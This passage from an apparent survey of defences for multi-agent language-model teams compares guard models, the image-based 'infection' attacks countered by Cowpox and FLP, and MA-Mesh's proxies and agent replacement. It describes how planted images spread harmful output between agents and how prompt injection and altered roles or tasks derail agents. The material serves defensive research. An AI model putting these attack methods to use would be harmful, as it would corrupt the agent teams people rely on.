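On GSM8K, removing agents left the team with ten fewer correct answers out of 60 than using no defence. The attack there was weak, so a guard could help the team less than its mistakes could hurt it. Guidance also lowered the score, although it removed no agents. Some of the damage may therefore come from questioning the agents, or from steering those that were already heading for the right answer.

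With Qwen agents, guidance scored higher than removal in all five tests, by one to four questions. Across both models, guidance did better in seven of the ten tests, removal did better in two, and they tied in one. These results slightly favour correcting agents over removing them, but most of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The figures also come from a competitor of AgentXposed, whose own developers might report better results for it.

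In both modes, the guard model used about 65% as many input tokens as the agents and twice as many output tokens. Guidance used no fewer tokens than removal, presumably because the questioning used most of them.

### When every agent gets the same cure

Another way to correct agents is to spread a cure along the routes that an attack uses. Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, argue that such a shared cure stops the attack but makes agents more alike.

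They study agents that talk about pictures. In each round, 128 agents form random pairs. One agent in each pair picks an image from its album of ten and asks a question about it, and the other answers and adds the image to its own album. The attacker plants an image that agents pick unusually often and that makes them produce harmful output. If *p* is the share of infected agents, it changes from round to round as follows:

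*p*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *p<sub>t</sub>* + ½ · *a* · *p<sub>t</sub>* · (1 − *p<sub>t</sub>*) − *b* · *p<sub>t</sub>*

Here *a* is the chance that an infected agent infects a healthy partner, and *b* is the chance that an infected agent recovers by itself. The factor ½ appears because only the agent asking the question passes on an image. If four agents are infected at the start, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the formula gives 51% infected after eight rounds. Infection reached 53% in an undefended test with the small model LLaVA-1.5-7B.

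Cowpox, an earlier defence, releases a harmless image that agents pick even more readily than the harmful one. Ma and colleagues measure the effect on diversity with entropy:

*E* = −Σ *P*(image) · log *P*(image)

*E* is 2.30 if agents pick ten images equally often and 0 if they always pick the same one. A successful cure pushes *E* towards 0, as the attack does, because the agents all end up picking the cure.

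In one LLaVA test over 64 rounds, agents under Cowpox chose from a narrower range of pictures than an unattacked team, keeping 42% of its image entropy. Agents with no defence kept 27%. Cowpox also changed what its agents talked about, but their conversations were about as varied as the unattacked team's, with an average spread of 0.56 compared with 0.51.

Ma and colleagues' method, Foresight-Guided Local Purification (FLP), cleans each agent separately. Before an agent talks to others, it simulates conversations between several invented characters. If the agent is infected, its characters keep returning to the harmful image instead of picking different images and saying different things, as a healthy agent's characters do. FLP treats the agent as infected if both the images and the text are less varied than they normally are in healthy teams.

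If the agent's rehearsed conversations have changed sharply since the previous round, FLP treats this as a recent infection and deletes the newest image and conversation. Otherwise, it splits the album in half, tests each half, and keeps splitting any suspicious group until it has three or fewer images, then deletes the whole group. In an album of ten with one harmful image, this also deletes one or two of the nine healthy images. In a test with 1,000 agents, FLP removed 97.7% of harmful images and kept 80.6% of healthy ones. Airlock, which lacks this kind of repair, blocked actions but left the bad schedule in the assistant's memory.

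Under FLP, at most 5.47% of LLaVA agents ever became infected, and in most settings none did. Under Cowpox, nearly all of them were infected at some point, although many recovered. FLP kept all of the image entropy with LLaVA, but with another model, InternVL2-8B, it kept only 54% over 64 rounds even though no agent became infected. Deleting healthy images may be part of the reason.

FLP wrongly flagged 5.7% to 7.1% of healthy agents. Ma and colleagues write that 70% of the agents in this test carried harmful images, but their precision and accuracy figures are consistent with 30%. Some of their other tables have identical rows of results for different attacks or models, which suggests copying errors.

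FLP needs no training, but every agent has to rehearse conversations before real ones. The standard version, with four characters, took twice as long as a version with one, and eight characters took four times as long. Ma and colleagues suggest running the rehearsals while agents are idle. They tested only agents that share images and gave them no task to complete, so the results don't show whether lost diversity lowers task accuracy.

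Their argument about diversity also applies to INFA-Guard, which replaces every attacker with the same healthy agent and has one model rewrite every infected reply. Both steps make a team more uniform, much as a shared cure does.

### Rebuilding the agent for its own job

A faulty agent should be replaced by one with the same role, such as a programmer by another programmer. *MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) describes a system that builds a new agent for the role instead of copying another agent on the team.

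A planning model first divides the task and assigns the roles. Each agent then gets a proxy, a program that passes on all its messages and reviews other agents' work from the standpoint of that agent's role. When an architect agent delivers a website design, for example, one developer's proxy checks the data formats and another's checks the page templates. If the work falls short, the proxy returns it with comments. If an agent fails repeatedly or doesn't answer in time, a separate "meta-agent" creates a successor with a revised role description. The successor receives the original inputs but none of the memory its predecessor built up afterwards, so that errors don't carry over.

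In one run, a fault garbled the role description of an architect agent, and the agent's design gave a data file the wrong name. The replacement agent's description included a rule to match the names in the task exactly, and its design was correct.

Lee and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini agents on web development, on the design of programs with graphical interfaces, on questions that require tools (GAIA), and on graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). They shut down each agent with a probability of 30%, or garbled the instructions or outputs of about 20% of agents. A combined test used all three faults. Removing parts of MA-Mesh shows what each contributes to task accuracy:

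| Version | Web, no faults | Web, shutdowns | Web, all faults | Science, no faults | Science, shutdowns | Science, all faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MA-Mesh | 59.68% | 53.98% | 49.76% | 67.68% | 61.87% | 61.45% |
| No replacement | 52.50% | 3.50% | 4.13% | 61.62% | 53.03% | 46.46% |
| No peer review | 49.89% | 52.27% | 17.57% | 60.61% | 59.09% | 52.02% |
| Neither | 46.06% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 58.59% | 50.00% | 43.94% |

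Shutting down an agent affects its team much as isolating it does, so these runs give a rare measure of how much work a team loses to isolation when no other agent takes over the job. Without replacement, shutdowns reduced accuracy by 49 points in web development, where agents build on each other's work, but by less than nine points on science questions, where agents mostly debate the same problem.

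MA-Mesh also improved results when there were no faults, by 14 points in web development and 9 on science questions, evidently because its proxies caught ordinary mistakes too. Under the measure that Hagag and colleagues use for useful work lost to a defence, this counts as a gain.

Creating a new role description isn't always necessary. After simple shutdowns, restarting the same agent gave 46.00% in web development, not far below MA-Mesh's 53.98%. But when Lee and colleagues injected a prompt that made an agent repeat itself until it ran out of time, restarting gave 13.36%, compared with 57.51% for MA-Mesh, because the restarted agent got the same harmful instructions again.

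The MA-Mesh tests also include deliberate attacks on about 20% of agents. The defence used for comparison combined Huang and colleagues' inspector with their instruction to challenge other agents' work.

| Attack | Web, challenge and inspect | Web, MA-Mesh | Interfaces, challenge and inspect | Interfaces, MA-Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered role description | 15.14% | 48.00% | 6.80% | 63.95% |
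| Altered task | 6.11% | 53.77% | 8.52% | 52.98% |
| Altered output | 4.13% | 44.39% | 4.44% | 52.14% |

Part of the gap comes from how the teams were formed, since the rival defence ran on MetaGPT's fixed team while MA-Mesh planned a team for each task. When Lee and colleagues added MA-Mesh to MetaGPT, accuracy on interface tasks under shutdowns rose from 7.39% to 66.86%. They didn't compare MA-Mesh with G-Safeguard or INFA-Guard.

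False alarms were common on some tasks. On GAIA with garbled instructions, the proxies found 83% of the affected agents and had an F1 score of 0.59. F1 combines recall with precision, so the precision follows from the two figures:

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = 0.59 × 0.83 / (1.66 − 0.59) ≈ 0.46

More than half of the agents that the proxies identified as faulty were healthy. In those runs MA-Mesh still scored 26.46%, compared with 32.73% without faults. A healthy agent removed by mistake is replaced by another with the same job, so a false alarm mostly wastes time and loses whatever the agent had worked out. The time limit matters for the same reason. In web development with all faults, accuracy rose from 43.66% to 52.72% when MA-Mesh waited 200 seconds instead of 100 before giving up on an agent.

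In Lee and colleagues' cost comparison, MA-Mesh averaged $0.170 in model fees and 4.5 minutes, compared with $0.204 and 8.3 minutes for the rival defence. Review and replacement made up $0.055 of MA-Mesh's fees, adding about half to the cost of the agents' own work. Running the proxies on GPT-5.4 raised accuracy on interface tasks with garbled instructions from 65.30% to 75.27%, but raised the total cost from $0.186 to $1.616.

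Lee and colleagues assume that the proxies and the meta-agent always work, so they did not test what happens if an attacker corrupts one of them. Starting again from the original inputs helps only if those inputs are sound. If the false amendment in the contract example were in a database that agent 2 consults for every job, its successor would read the same record and could answer 90 days again.
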